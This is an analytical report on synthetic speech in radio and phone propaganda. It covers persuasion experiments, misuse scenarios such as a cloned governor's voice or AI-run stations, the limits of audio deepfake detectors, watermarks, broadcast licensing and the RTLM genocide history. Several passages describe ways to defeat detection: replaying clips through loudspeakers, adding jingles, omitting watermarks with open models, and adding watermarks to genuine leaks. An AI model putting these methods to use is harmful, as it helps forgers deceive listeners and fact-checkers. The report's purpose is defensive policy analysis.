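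Eight weeks of hidden arguments about basic income moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. In a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, those effects would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. Only 60% of the people whose chatbot was meant to raise basic income had it come up at least once, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to the home screen.

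Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Even if the whole effect fell on the 60% who encountered the subject, it would be about 0.057 standard deviations for them, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The chatbot also mentioned basic income only in passing, at most once in a relevant session, which is weaker than arguing for it.

Radio differs from this experiment in ways that help a propagandist. A presenter chooses the subject and can argue about it for an hour without waiting for a chance to raise it. Radio listeners in poor rural areas also have fewer alternatives than American chatbot users. In Burkina Faso, ordinary programmes apparently changed women's behaviour once they had a free radio, so the women already wanted to listen and lacked only a radio.

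Demand for news also rises sharply in an emergency, when the state broadcaster may not be reporting it, as happened in Rwanda in April 1994. People who urgently want information and can't get it from a source they normally trust may accept it from a voice they would otherwise ignore.

Ohamadike says that rural listeners have had less practice in doubting what they hear, but he offers no measurements, and villagers in Mali did not become much more supportive of the junta after hearing state radio. He also says that voice tools can imitate regional accents well enough to deceive people, but current tests do not support this for several large African languages. He estimates that Russia's influence operations in Africa cost around $750,000 a month. At that budget, presenters' wages were never much of an obstacle, so cheap synthetic speech probably matters more to small operations than to large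 ones.

The disagreement is partly about different kinds of misuse. Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument is strongest on volume, because extra airtime doesn't bring extra listeners. Ohamadike's is strongest on impersonation, because a fake clip that a producer accepts reaches the station's existing audience. Evidence that stations regularly aired such clips, or nearly always rejected them, would do more to settle the argument than another chatbot trial.

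### What a harmful broadcast needs

Speech synthesis and the language models that write its scripts make some parts of a broadcast cheaper, but not others.

| Requirement | Does synthesis make it cheaper? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Yes | Errors in weaker languages, and missing local knowledge |
| Voice | Yes, by far the most | Very little: a short clip costs a few cents |
| Local language | In some places | Good in Swahili and Hindi, weaker in Yoruba and Shona |
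| Transmitter | No | Equipment, power and a site cost the same as before |
| Permission to broadcast | Sometimes | A station still needs a licence, but a clone may fool a producer who has access to the airwaves |
| Trust | It can borrow trust but not build it | The real speaker can deny the recording |
| People ready to act | No | Depends on armed groups, grievances and who holds power |

The Rwandan radio station RTLM had everything in the table without AI-generated voices, but by the best-known estimate its broadcasts account for only about a tenth of the genocide's participants.

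Leaders who spread falsehoods themselves do not need a voice clone. Okolo (2024), in *African Democracy in the Era of Generative Disinformation*, cites an estimate that disinformation about HIV and antiretroviral drugs led to more than 300,000 deaths in South Africa between 2000 and 2005. President Thabo Mbeki was the most prominent person to question the science. Okolo adds that state and private broadcasters can spread false claims by radio and television long before anyone amplifies them online.

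A synthetic voice adds most when a propagandist lacks a particular person's cooperation. A forger can fake a recording of a general ordering an attack. A foreign operation can broadcast in a language that none of its staff know, at least where the software handles that language well. An owner can run a station without presenters who might object, tell a newspaper what they had to read out, or leave, as more moderate staff gradually left Radio Rwanda before the genocide. According to Farm Radio International, Tingo AI Radio in Lagos already broadcasts on FM without human presenters.

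### Three scenarios

The table compares these uses, with and without synthetic voices, in a hypothetical region with a million adults. The number who act on a message is the number it reaches, times the share of them it convinces, times the share of convinced people who then do what it urges. All the figures are illustrative, and several are guesses.

| Scenario | People reached | Convinced | Convinced people who act | People who act |
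|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis: cloned leader | 200,000 | 50% | 1% | 1,000 |
| Crisis: spliced recording or human mimic | 50,000 | 30% | 1% | 150 |
| Captured station: generated talk | 50,000 | 7% | 60% | 2,100 |
| Captured station: human presenters | 50,000 | 7% | 60% | 2,100 |
| Phone calls: AI conversation | 100,000 | 3% | 20% | 600 |
| Phone calls: recorded human message | 100,000 | 2% | 20% | 400 |

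The actions are not equally serious. In the crisis, people might join a mob or flee down a dangerous road, while in the other two cases they vote or decide to stay at home on election day.

Suppose that during a crisis a popular radio station plays a cloned clip of the governor saying that a neighbouring group is about to attack. The example assumes that the producer accepts the clone but would have rejected a clumsy edit, which would then have circulated only as a voice note. This difference in reach matters more than the difference in belief. If the producer phones the governor's office before playing the clip, its audience falls from 200,000 to 50,000, and the number who act on it falls from 1,000 to 250.

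In this example, half of those who hear the clip believe it. Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study accepted a clone's identity more often than that, but some people who recognised the voice would still doubt the message. An official denial would probably follow within a day, as one did in Russia in 2023. A mob could gather in that time, and listeners without another source of news might hear the denial late or never.

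The 1% who act is the least certain number in the table. It might be much higher in a town with an armed militia and close to zero where nobody has organised to fight. It may also be higher for a broadcast than for a clip that people hear alone, because listeners know that others are hearing it too.

A forger cannot repeat this trick indefinitely. Each fake that officials expose gives producers a reason to check the next one.

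A party could buy a small station and fill its schedule with generated talk for months. This estimate assumes that one adult in twenty listens and that the station persuades 10% of the 70% of listeners who do not already support the party, which is 7% of all listeners. It also assumes that 60% of the people won over vote. Human presenters would do equally well on these assumptions, so using generated speech saves the owner money but wins no extra votes. If generated speech still had only 78% of the effect of a human voice, as in OpenAI's 2024 test, the station would win about 1,640 votes instead of 2,100.

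If wages were keeping the party off the air, however, synthesis accounts for all 2,100 votes, because the party would not have broadcast without it. The same reasoning applies to an owner who cannot find presenters willing to read the script, or who wants to run ten stations in ten languages from one office. Each station would still need a frequency and listeners, so the gain would grow with the number of audiences the owner reached, not with the hours of speech produced.

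This scenario is harder to notice than a forged speech because there may be no false statement to expose. A station can choose its topics, invent a few callers and slant every story without prompting a denial. It can also change what listeners think other people believe and accept, an effect this table leaves out.

**Mass phone calls.** A campaign calls several hundred thousand people, and 100,000 of them listen to the end. Calling that many people does not require AI speech. *FormBharo* (2026), which describes a voice agent that fills in forms by phone for mothers in rural India, reports that voice services in poorer countries already reach whole populations, with about 1.2 million calls a day in one case. Synthesis mainly allows the call to respond to the listener. The table assumes that an AI conversation is one and a half times as persuasive as a recorded message, a ratio taken from Hackenburg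 and colleagues' text trials.

That ratio may be too generous for a phone call. People in the trials expected a discussion and were paid for it, but someone who answers an unexpected call can hang up. A machine can also misunderstand people on the phone, since callers on a form-filling line hesitate and correct themselves halfway through an answer. People may also dislike AI outreach, since *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) finds a penalty for it among people in the United States and Britain who imagined a campaign contacting them.

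Designers are learning how to make such calls more welcome. In *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (2026), researchers in the Indian states of Uttar Pradesh and Bihar built a phone survey agent that adapted to each person's replies. One version also matched its voice to the respondent's gender and used respectful kinship terms. The trial aimed to increase survey participation, but a campaign or a fraudster could use the same methods.

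A conversation can change behaviour as well as opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour in experiments that included petitions. The experiments did not involve phone calls to people who read little, so the table's figure of 20% who act is only a guess.

A calling campaign that uses a synthetic voice still needs a phone company to carry the calls, much as a radio station needs a transmitter. Steve Kramer paid a magician $150 to make the fake Biden recording, according to Barrington and colleagues. The phone company that carried the calls was fined $1 million, which gives other carriers a reason to check what they transmit.

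## Can generated speech be detected before or after it goes on air?

A station can run a suspicious file through detection software before playing it. A regulator or monitoring group usually has only what a receiver picked up, after the sound has passed through a studio and a transmitter. Detection software can be very accurate on clean recordings from speech systems it was trained on, but most recordings that reach a radio station are not clean and come from unknown sources.

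### How a spoof detector works

A spoof detector is software that scores a recording as human or synthetic speech. King says all current detectors have two parts. The first turns the sound into measurements, and the second, a classifier, turns the measurements into a score. Engineers design some of the measurements by hand, and others come from large models trained on many hours of recorded real speech. Developers train the classifier on clips labelled real or fake until its scores separate the two.

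The operator then has to choose a threshold. Suppose higher scores mean "more likely real" and someone tests a detector on 100 real clips and 100 fakes. With the threshold at 40, it wrongly flags 5 real clips and misses 20 fakes. With the threshold at 60, it flags 10 real clips and misses 10 fakes. The two error rates now match, so the equal error rate is 10%. If no threshold makes them match, researchers average the two rates at the threshold where they are closest, according to *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025). Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%.

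The equal error rate is useful for comparing detectors, but it overstates how well they work in practice. Researchers use the correct labels for the test recordings to find the threshold at which the rates of false alarms and missed fakes are equal. A newsroom doesn't have those labels, so it must fix a threshold beforehand, which may not suit the next recording.

Detectors often miss generated speech because they learn the flaws of the speech systems in their training data. King says that most of the best ones rely on tiny defects in the waveform, and a new system leaves different defects. Some detectors failed even on a system they had trained on, after researchers rebuilt it with different data or a different random starting number. King thinks a typical computer science undergraduate could make such changes.

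Detectors can also learn quirks of the test data instead of signs of fake speech. In two widely used test sets, the real clips had longer silences at the beginning and end than the fakes, so a detector could score well by measuring silence. Singh, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, cite research in which detectors with 99% accuracy on a standard test had equal error rates above 50% on outside recordings. They work for UncovAI, a company with its own detector, but King, who has no such interest, reaches a similar conclusion.

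Competitions give a fairer picture because the organisers hold back the test recordings. In *AT-ADD* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), teams trained detectors on speech from 20 generators, and the organisers tested them on speech from others. On a 100-point scale that gives real and fake clips equal weight, the best entry scored 90.7 and the best standard detector 76.7. The top five entries caught nearly all the fakes from most of the new generators, but on average only 73% of those from one called BigVGAN.

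Companies that sell detectors tend to advertise accuracy of about 99%. Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* notes that these figures cannot be compared, because each company picks its own test recordings and threshold. On the Podonos test, which uses newer speech systems, two commercial detectors scored above 96%.

### Eleven detectors in 66 languages

Borodin and colleagues ran 11 public detectors on their 2,732 hours of synthetic speech in 66 languages, of which only Swahili is from sub-Saharan Africa. They set each detector's threshold at its equal error rate on six existing collections of real and fake speech combined. They then kept that threshold fixed, which is close to what a newsroom would do with a downloaded tool. The table shows the share of synthetic clips each detector caught in three of the languages.

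| Detector | English | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| aasist3 | 93.33% | 98.18% | 99.62% |
| df_arena_1b | 87.11% | 93.66% | 70.12% |
| df_arena_500 | 40.00% | 6.59% | 58.81% |
| rescapsguard | 13.34% | 0.48% | 49.88% |
| res2tcn | 0.81% | 0.00% | 31.69% |
| w2v2_300 | 62.27% | 97.06% | 28.09% |
| ssl_aasist | 10.56% | 18.85% | 9.74% |
| tcm_add | 12.89% | 7.71% | 9.02% |
| sls | 11.31% | 0.00% | 5.46% |
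| nes2net | 5.78% | 0.09% | 2.53% |
| w2v2_1b | 7.91% | 1.23% | 0.22% |

The detectors ranged from catching almost none of the Swahili fakes to catching almost all of them. But seven of the 11 also caught less than 14% of the English fakes, so an unfamiliar language cannot fully explain the misses.

The best Swahili score, from aasist3, is also less impressive than it looks, because a detector that readily calls things fake will catch most fakes. On the six collections, aasist3 had an equal error rate of 41%, so at the threshold Borodin and colleagues used, it flagged about 41% of the real speech in them. How much real Swahili it would have flagged is unknown, because the study included no real Swahili speech. The researchers left it out because real recordings from another source would differ from the synthetic ones in microphone, speaker and text, and a detector could appear to succeed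 by picking up those differences.

Borodin and colleagues argue that language itself affects detection, because results changed sharply even when the speech system stayed the same. The detector aasist3 caught nearly all the Danish fakes made with a system called Piper, but almost none of the Welsh ones. This is good evidence that a detector's score in one language is a poor guide to its score in another. It is weaker evidence that language caused the difference, since each language had its own default voice, and those voices were probably trained on different recordings. All the Swahili speech came from a single system, so the Swahili results may reflect that system as much as the language.

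The paper's averages show that ten of the 11 detectors caught slightly more fakes in languages with few public recordings than across all 66 languages, although the paper says several did noticeably worse in those languages.

Xie and colleagues could also measure errors on real speech. Across 58 languages, the amount of training data in a language was only weakly linked to how well the top five systems did. Their average score was 81.7 in languages with fewer than 100 training clips and 86.8 in those with at least 1,000. The winning system's score rose only from 90.2 to 91.8, so a well-built detector may work well even in a language it was barely trained on.

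Chetia Phukan, Girish and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the SEA Gap*, found that detectors trained mainly on English did poorly on Hindi, Tamil, Thai, Indonesian, Malay and Vietnamese, but improved when their training included those languages. They attribute the poor results to differences in sounds, tone and rhythm.

Recordings suitable for training and testing detectors are scarce. Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets*, examined 39 collections of fake speech and found that 25 cover a single language, usually English or Chinese. Many also take their real speech from the same few sources. A developer who trains on one collection and tests on another may unknowingly test on voices that were in the training data, which makes a detector look more adaptable than it is.

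### When most clips are real

Suppose a station receives 1,000 clips, of which 10 are synthetic, and uses a detector that misclassifies 10% of each kind. The detector catches 9 of the synthetic clips but also flags 99 of the 990 real ones. Of its 108 flags, 9 are correct, or one in twelve.

The table repeats this calculation for other error rates and shares of synthetic clips. Each figure is the percentage of flags that are correct.

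| Detector's error rate | 1 clip in 100 is synthetic | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 31% | 80% |
| 10% | 8% | 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 16% | 68% | 95% |
| 1% | 50% | 92% | 99% |

A detector that is nearly useless for screening everything can still be quite useful for checking one doubtful clip. If an anonymous recording of a candidate confessing to vote-rigging surfaces two days before an election, it might have an even chance of being fake. If the 10% detector flags the recording, that chance rises to 90%, and if the detector passes it, the chance falls to 10%. Neither result is certain enough to justify accusing someone of forgery on air, but either is a good reason to phone the candidate's office or hold the clip back.

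An operator can also set the threshold so that the detector rarely flags real speech, but it will then miss more fakes. In a test by the detection company Neural Defend (*Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, 2026), the company's detector passed more than 99% of real clips but caught only 58% of fakes that someone had played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. In the example of 1,000 clips, it would catch about 6 fakes, miss 4 and raise at most 10 false alarms.

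Detectors can also do harm by labelling real recordings as fake. The five best systems in Xie and colleagues' competition correctly identified most real recordings, but in one collection they recognised between 17% and 80% of the real ones. A politician whose genuine words had leaked could easily exploit the liar's dividend by running the recording through several detectors and publishing only the one "fake" result.

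### Phone lines, loudspeakers and FM

Phones and messaging apps compress speech to save data, which removes some of the fine detail that detectors use. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, tested a simple detector based on 36 measurements of the voice. Its equal error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when the test speech had gone through several kinds of compression and transmission. The rate for a version with only four measurements, all of the lowest resonance of the speaker's vocal tract, rose from 17.0% to 22.9%. The smaller detector's rate rose less mainly because it was less accurate to begin with, and both detectors got nearly a quarter of the compressed clips wrong.

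More powerful detectors can do better when trained on degraded audio. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) put more than 100,000 clips through a random series of changes, including background music, echo, sound effects, file compression and the narrow frequency range of phone calls. A free detector trained on an older collection had an equal error rate of 42.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The best competing team reached 5.1%, and the next three scored between 5.7% and 9.1%.

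Those results suggest that detection can still work on audio with ordinary damage, but they probably overstate how well it would work in a newsroom. The speech was in English, Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese. Half the real clips came from a public collection that the teams may already have used for training, and only one clip in ten had the narrow frequency range of a phone call. The changes to the audio were also simulated. For *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) instead built a 600-hour collection by sending speech through real call platforms such as Zoom, whose noise filters change the sound in ways outsiders cannot easily copy. Podonos has also prepared telephone versions of its test, but nobody had published results on them by November 2026, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026).

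Steady background noise seems to be a smaller problem. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruptions* covers 10 detectors and 18 kinds of audio corruption, and most detectors held up well against noise. But *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (2026) reports that adding even a short non-speech sound to a synthetic voice can reduce one of the best detectors to nearly random guessing. Such sounds are common on radio, including jingles and music under the headlines.

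Playing a fake aloud and recording it again is one of the most effective ways to hide it from a detector. People often do this without meaning to deceive anyone, as when a listener records the radio on a phone or a presenter holds a phone up to the studio microphone. *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2025) tested re-recording with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone in six languages. The equal error rate of the best of six open detectors rose from 4.7% to 18.2%. Neural Defend's detection rate of 99.84% was for fakes that had not yet been played through a loudspeaker. The best entries in Xie and colleagues' competition did better on re-recorded fakes, catching on average 83% of one set and 87% of another. Several of the teams had trained on simulated re-recordings.

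There seems to be no published test of speech detectors on audio from an FM receiver. The closest is a study described in BMAT's *First, video killed the radio star* (2026), which compares the detection of AI-generated music in broadcasts and on streaming services. Music and speech generators leave different traces, so the study is a poor guide to detecting forged speeches.

Some of broadcasting's effect on detectors can be worked out from the frequencies each type of radio carries. Developers commonly test detectors on sound with 16,000 samples a second, which captures frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. FM carries sound up to about 15,000 hertz, so a good FM signal loses little that these detectors use. Medium-wave and shortwave radio carry a much narrower range, closer to that of a phone call, and shortwave fades in and out.

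How the station processes the sound before transmission may matter more. Most stations even out the loudness of their programmes so that they are easy to hear in a car or a market. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) tested a similar treatment, which quietened the loudest parts of the speech and raised the background noise, and found that detectors then flagged real people more often. The detectors had apparently learned to associate evenly loud, noisy speech with synthesis. If used to monitor radio broadcasts, they might flag many real presenters.

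All of this favours checking before broadcast. A producer who has the original file can test it before the studio adds music and evens out the loudness. But the "original" is often a voice note that has already passed through several phones.

### Watermarks and signed records

The makers of speech software could make detection easier by adding a watermark to the audio it generates. A watermark is a hidden signal that software can recognise later. *FakeMark* (2025) describes software that adds a faint pattern to synthetic speech at the moments when the voice is speaking, without changing the recording's length. The pattern carries a code for the system that made the speech, which a matching detector later reads.

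King describes a watermark called WavMark, which its developers trained to withstand compression, added noise, echo and filtering. Broadcasting does much the same kinds of damage to audio. He calls watermarking a mature technology but says it is hard to know how many commercial speech products use it.

Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave out the step that adds a watermark, so the watermark's strength matters less than who applies it. Open models now cover hundreds of languages, including Wolof and Pulaar, so a forger could avoid watermarks and still use the local language. The spliced recording of Atiku Abubakar from before Nigeria's 2023 election would have carried no watermark either, because it seems to have been made from real speech. A detected watermark is strong evidence that software produced the sound, but a listener learns almost nothing when the detector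 finds none.

Watermarks can also make ordinary detectors less reliable. *The Watermark Shortcut*, a 2026 paper, compares two detectors that differed only in whether the fakes in their training data carried a watermark. The one trained on watermarked fakes did worse on unmarked audio, missed fakes whose watermark had been removed, and flagged real recordings that had a watermark added. The other detector had none of these problems. Someone embarrassed by a genuine leak could therefore circulate a copy with a watermark added, and some detectors would flag it as fake.

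A signed provenance record is data attached to a file that shows who made it, when and with what tool. It includes a digital signature that no longer matches if anyone alters the contents. The best-known standard is C2PA, from a coalition of technology and media companies. For example, an election commission could sign its announcements so that a station could check the signature before airing one.

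A signed record is stored in the audio file, not in the sound itself, so it is lost when the file is broadcast by radio, and a listener in a village has nothing to check. It is also lost when someone re-records the clip, and it may not survive an app that compresses the file again. As with watermarks, a missing signature proves little while most genuine recordings have none. Signed records can help an editor confirm that an announcement is authentic, but they will rarely help anyone prove that a voice note is forged.

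### Ghana's fact-checkers in 2024

During Ghana's election campaign, fact-checkers at Dubawa ran recordings that imitated Mahama and Bawumia through three detection services, Hive Moderation, Resemble AI and Deepware. The results were inconsistent, so they compared the clips with earlier recordings of the two men instead.

Kunle Adebajo, head of investigations at the Nigerian news organisation HumAngle, told Dubawa that detection tools sometimes contradict one another, sometimes flag real speech and often cost money. Silas Jonathan, who manages digital investigations at the centre that runs Dubawa, said some tools gave false results on recordings of his own voice. Elizabeth Ogunbamowo, a Dubawa fact-checker, said she had dropped some claims during Nigeria's 2023 election because she could not be sure of them. She had also seen journalists check audio with a tool designed for video.

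This is unsurprising given the laboratory results, because the clips had travelled through WhatsApp and TikTok and the detectors had probably been trained on few Ghanaian voices. *Synthetic Audio Detectors Put to the Test*, by journalists at DW Innovation, part of Germany's international broadcaster, adds that different speech systems require different detectors. When three tools disagree, it may be because only one of them was trained on speech from the system that made the clip.

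Adebajo recommends first testing each tool with one file known to be real and one known to be fake, which is sensible but too small a test. A tool that is right 75% of the time would pass it 56% of the time, and a tool that guesses would pass 25% of the time. Twenty recordings would test a tool much better, especially if they included real speeches by the same politician that had been sent through WhatsApp.

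The manual method requires studying how someone talks well enough to judge a clip, which can take a week and sometimes months, according to Chioma Iruke of the Centre for Democracy and Development in Nigeria. The fact-checkers needed an answer within hours for the clips that appeared four days before Ghana voted. The method also gets harder as software improves, since Adebajo notes that forgers can now add breathing and background noise.

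### Searching the airwaves

Once generated speech has aired, the first difficulty is finding it. Ghana's FM stations produce 10,000 or more hours of sound each day, or about 1.2 million 30-second clips. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of real speech would raise about 12,000 false alarms a day, far more than any fact-checking team could listen to.

Monitors can instead search for words in a broadcast. A receiver records the station, speech recognition software turns the sound into text, and a person or another program searches the text for names, places and claims. Ogunbamowo mentions one such tool, DUBAWA Audio, which extracts claims from recordings and saves fact-checkers time. Dubawa gives no error rate for it.

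Speech recognition software has high error rates in many of the relevant languages. The models that Diack and colleagues tested in African languages got nearly half the words wrong, even when people were calmly describing pictures. A phone-in with music, two people talking at once and a mixture of Hausa and English would be harder. Phone compression is less of a problem. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* reports that Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, got 8 to 11 words in 100 wrong on the Podonos clips after two kinds of mobile-phone compression.

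Even poor transcripts can be useful for detecting repeated messages. If software gets each word right 55% of the time, it will get a two-word name right about 30% of the time. If a station says the name ten times, there is about a 97% chance that the transcript will include it at least once. This assumes that errors are independent, but in practice software may get an unfamiliar name wrong every time, so monitors would need to add local names to its vocabulary. Even so, transcription is probably better suited to detecting months of slanted programming than a forged clip played once.

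Transcripts also have an advantage over spoof detectors for this kind of programming, because they don't depend on how the station made the voice. This matters because a station can use synthetic presenters harmlessly or incite violence with human ones. But a transcript doesn't show whether the governor's voice on the morning show was really the governor's. To check that, someone has to run a detector on the recording, though only on one suspicious clip instead of a million ordinary ones. This works only if somebody kept the recording, since an FM broadcast leaves no copy.

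## Can broadcast licensing and AI law contain the risk?

Detecting generated speech on air helps little unless someone has the legal power to act on it. Governments have more such power over radio than over most media, because a station needs a frequency, a mast and premises that inspectors can visit. Licensing can restrain an owner who fills a station with generated propaganda, but it does little when the government itself supports a station's propaganda, as Rwanda's did in 1994.

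### What a licence controls

Two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so nearly every country requires broadcasters to have a license. The regulator assigns the frequency, caps the transmitter's power and sets an expiry date. It usually adds conditions on content, such as a minimum of local programming, fair treatment of election candidates and a ban on incitement.

The licence holder is normally responsible for everything the station airs, including the words of callers, advertisers and outside producers who buy a slot. If a station plays a clone of a governor's voice, the regulator can act against the station without finding the forger, so the producer has a good reason to phone the governor's office before airing the recording. Regulators can typically warn a station, order an on-air apology, fine the station, suspend it or withdraw its licence.

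Many routes for false audio lie outside this system.

| Route | Does a broadcasting licence reach it? |
|---|---|
| Private or community station | Yes |
| Airtime sold to an outside producer | Yes, through the station, though the producer needs no licence |
| State broadcaster | Often only in theory, because the government that would punish it also runs it |
| Unlicensed transmitter | No, so inspectors have to find it and seize it |
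| Signal from another country | No, since only the other country can withdraw the licence |
| Hijacked signal | No, because the licence holder is a victim |
| Voice note | No, and encryption usually stops the messaging company from hearing it |
| Automated phone call | No, though telephone law may apply |

Most known forgeries spread as voice notes and social media posts, so a broadcasting regulator could have acted only if a station had played one. Licensing is better suited to cases where an owner fills airtime with cheap generated talk. Regulators can limit how many stations one person owns, require owners to name their programme suppliers, and make a named editor responsible for each station, all without having to prove that a voice is synthetic.

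### RTLM's friends in government

The people who should have restrained RTLM supported it, including President Habyarimana and Ferdinand Nahimana, a founder of the station and former media regulator. Metzl (1997), in *Rwandan Genocide and the International Law of Radio Jamming*, adds that the chairman of its board, Félicien Kabuga, was the president's financial adviser and that the minister responsible for communications also supported the station.

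The information minister, Faustin Rucogoza, did try to enforce the rules. He summoned RTLM's managers in November 1993 and again in February 1994 to warn them that they were breaking the station's agreement with the government. RTLM stayed on air, and soldiers killed Rucogoza on 7 April, the day after the president's death.

The state also helped with RTLM's equipment. Dale (2001), in *Countering Hate Messages That Lead to Violence*, cites a former governor of Rwanda's central bank, who said the station drew its electricity directly from the president's buildings. Rebel bombing knocked RTLM off the air around 25 April, but within three days it was broadcasting again on Radio Rwanda's second channel.

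Rwanda had rules for broadcasters, but the people who controlled the army and the presidency wanted the station on air. They would also have enforced any stricter broadcasting law, and might have used it to close rival stations.

### What survived of the convictions

The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda, a UN court, convicted Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza and Hassan Ngeze in December 2003 of genocide, conspiracy, incitement and crimes against humanity. Barayagwiza was an RTLM executive and a leader of an extremist party, and Ngeze edited the newspaper *Kangura*. According to the tribunal's summary of the appeal (ICTR, 2007), the trial judges reduced Barayagwiza's life sentence to 35 years because of earlier violations of his rights.

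In November 2007 the appeal judges overturned several of the convictions. ICTR's *The Appeals Chamber Reduces Sentences* describes what remained.

| Defendant | Sentence at trial | Sentence after appeal | Basis of the surviving convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahimana | Life | 30 years | Failing to prevent or punish his staff's broadcasts after 6 April 1994 |
| Barayagwiza | 35 years | 32 years | Supervising roadblocks where militias killed Tutsi, and distributing weapons |
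| Ngeze | Life | 35 years | Inciting genocide in his newspaper, and aiding killings in the Gisenyi area |

The appeal judges confirmed that some RTLM broadcasts after 6 April directly incited genocide and contributed substantially to the killing of many Tutsi. But the surviving convictions for broadcasting cover only that period, after the killing had begun. For the station's first nine months, a regulator willing to enforce the licence would have been a better check than a criminal court.

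Nahimana's surviving convictions also depend on his subordinates' crimes. He was guilty as a superior because they incited genocide and he neither stopped nor punished them. If software had written and voiced the broadcasts, there might have been no guilty subordinate. Prosecutors would then probably have had to prove that Nahimana himself intended the incitement, which the appeal judges did not find. A law that makes a licence holder responsible for all output, however the station produces it, avoids this difficulty.

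Criminal law has the advantage of applying to speech in any medium. The tribunal sentenced the RTLM presenter Georges Ruggiu to 12 years in 2000. It later convicted the singer Simon Bikindi for using a loudspeaker on a truck to urge Hutu to exterminate Tutsi (Pauli 2010, *Killing the Microphone*). No broadcasting licence covers a loudspeaker or a voice note, but a prosecutor can use what people say through either as evidence of incitement.

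### The refusal to jam RTLM

Jamming means transmitting noise or another programme on a station's frequency so that listeners cannot hear it. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, asked other countries to jam RTLM, and they did not. Yanagizawa-Drott reports that the US Department of Defense put the total cost of jamming at about $4 million.

A Pentagon memo of 9 June 1994, in the US Department of Defense's *DoD Support for Humanitarian Efforts in Rwanda* (1994), gives the reasons for refusing to jam RTLM. No ground transmitter outside Rwanda could do the job, so the United States would have had to use Commando Solo, a slow aircraft that could barely defend itself and cost about $8,500 an hour to fly. To be fully effective, it would have had to jam RTLM around the clock until the massacres ended. Government lawyers thought that acting alone would violate international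 agreements on radio transmissions. Acting through the United Nations would probably have required a mandate under Chapter VII of its charter, which lets the Security Council authorise force. Either way, according to the memo, whoever did the jamming would no longer look neutral.

Other officials gave similar answers. Frank Wisner, the Pentagon's head of policy, wrote on 5 May that jamming would be "an ineffective and expensive mechanism" (The Independent, *America 'in touch with genocide suspect' as UN force left Rwanda*). Prudence Bushnell, a State Department official who had pressed for jamming, told The Nation that the Pentagon also expected Rwanda's hills to weaken the jamming signal (*What the West Gets Wrong About the Rwandan Genocide*).

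Jamming RTLM would have cost little for a military operation. At $8,500 an hour, continuous jamming would have cost $204,000 a day, so $4 million would have paid for about 20 days. Covering the roughly 100 days from 6 April until RTLM closed would have cost about $20 million. If jamming had removed all of Yanagizawa-Drott's estimated effect, it would have cost about $400 for each of the 51,000 people who would not have taken part, or about $2,300 each at the low end of his range, 9,000 people.

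Those figures assume that jamming worked perfectly and began at once. But the Pentagon received its first request in late April, and most of the killing was over by early May. If the station mainly made the killing start sooner, as Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues found, jamming would have had to start within days of the president's death. A flight approved on 5 May would have prevented much less.

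The legal objections to jamming RTLM were weaker than the practical ones. Telecommunications treaties forbid harmful interference with other countries' stations, but the Genocide Convention obliges states to prevent genocide and makes inciting it a crime. Dale argues that the Security Council could also have authorised jamming, but it seems that nobody raised the matter there during the genocide. Dale also reports that American officials first said jamming was too difficult and illegal, and later said that they couldn't find the frequency and that RTLM had closed by the time they were ready.

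Metzl, a former White House official, later proposed a UN unit that could monitor hostile broadcasts, answer them and, in extreme cases, jam them. Critics objected that he had not defined which broadcasts would qualify. The director of Radio Free Asia, an American-funded station, worried that China would ask for the right to jam broadcasts like his. Pauli tried to answer such concerns by listing factors to weigh before jamming a station, including competing stations, the speaker's authority, the political situation and the audience. Several of these factors match the conditions under which radio influenced violence in the studies of Rwanda and elsewhere.

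American officials were more willing to consider jamming a year later. In July 1995 Hutu extremists were running a hate station near the border between Burundi and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo). According to notes in the same Pentagon file, officials suggested that the United States could help Burundi buy jamming equipment and learn to use it if local forces could not find and destroy the transmitter. That would have avoided the cost of the aircraft and the objection about sovereignty.

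The refusal to jam RTLM is still a grievance in Rwanda. In KT Press's *When jamming hate radio RTLM was deemed too expensive to save lives* (2026), President Kagame cites the cost argument as evidence that foreign governments placed no value on Rwandan lives. Memories of RTLM also support his government's restrictions on speech.

### Rules on synthetic voices

Laws that deal specifically with synthetic voices are recent, and most cover some routes and miss others.

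| Place | Synthetic voices on radio | Phone calls | Must a label be audible? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, if they count as deepfakes | Yes, if an AI system talks with the listener | Yes | Whoever uses the system, and its maker |
| India | No, the 2026 rules cover online platforms | No | Yes, at the start of online audio | The platform |
| United States | No general federal rule | Yes, automated calls usually need consent | No | The caller, and sometimes the phone company |
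| Nigeria | Only under general broadcasting rules | Only under general laws | No | The station |

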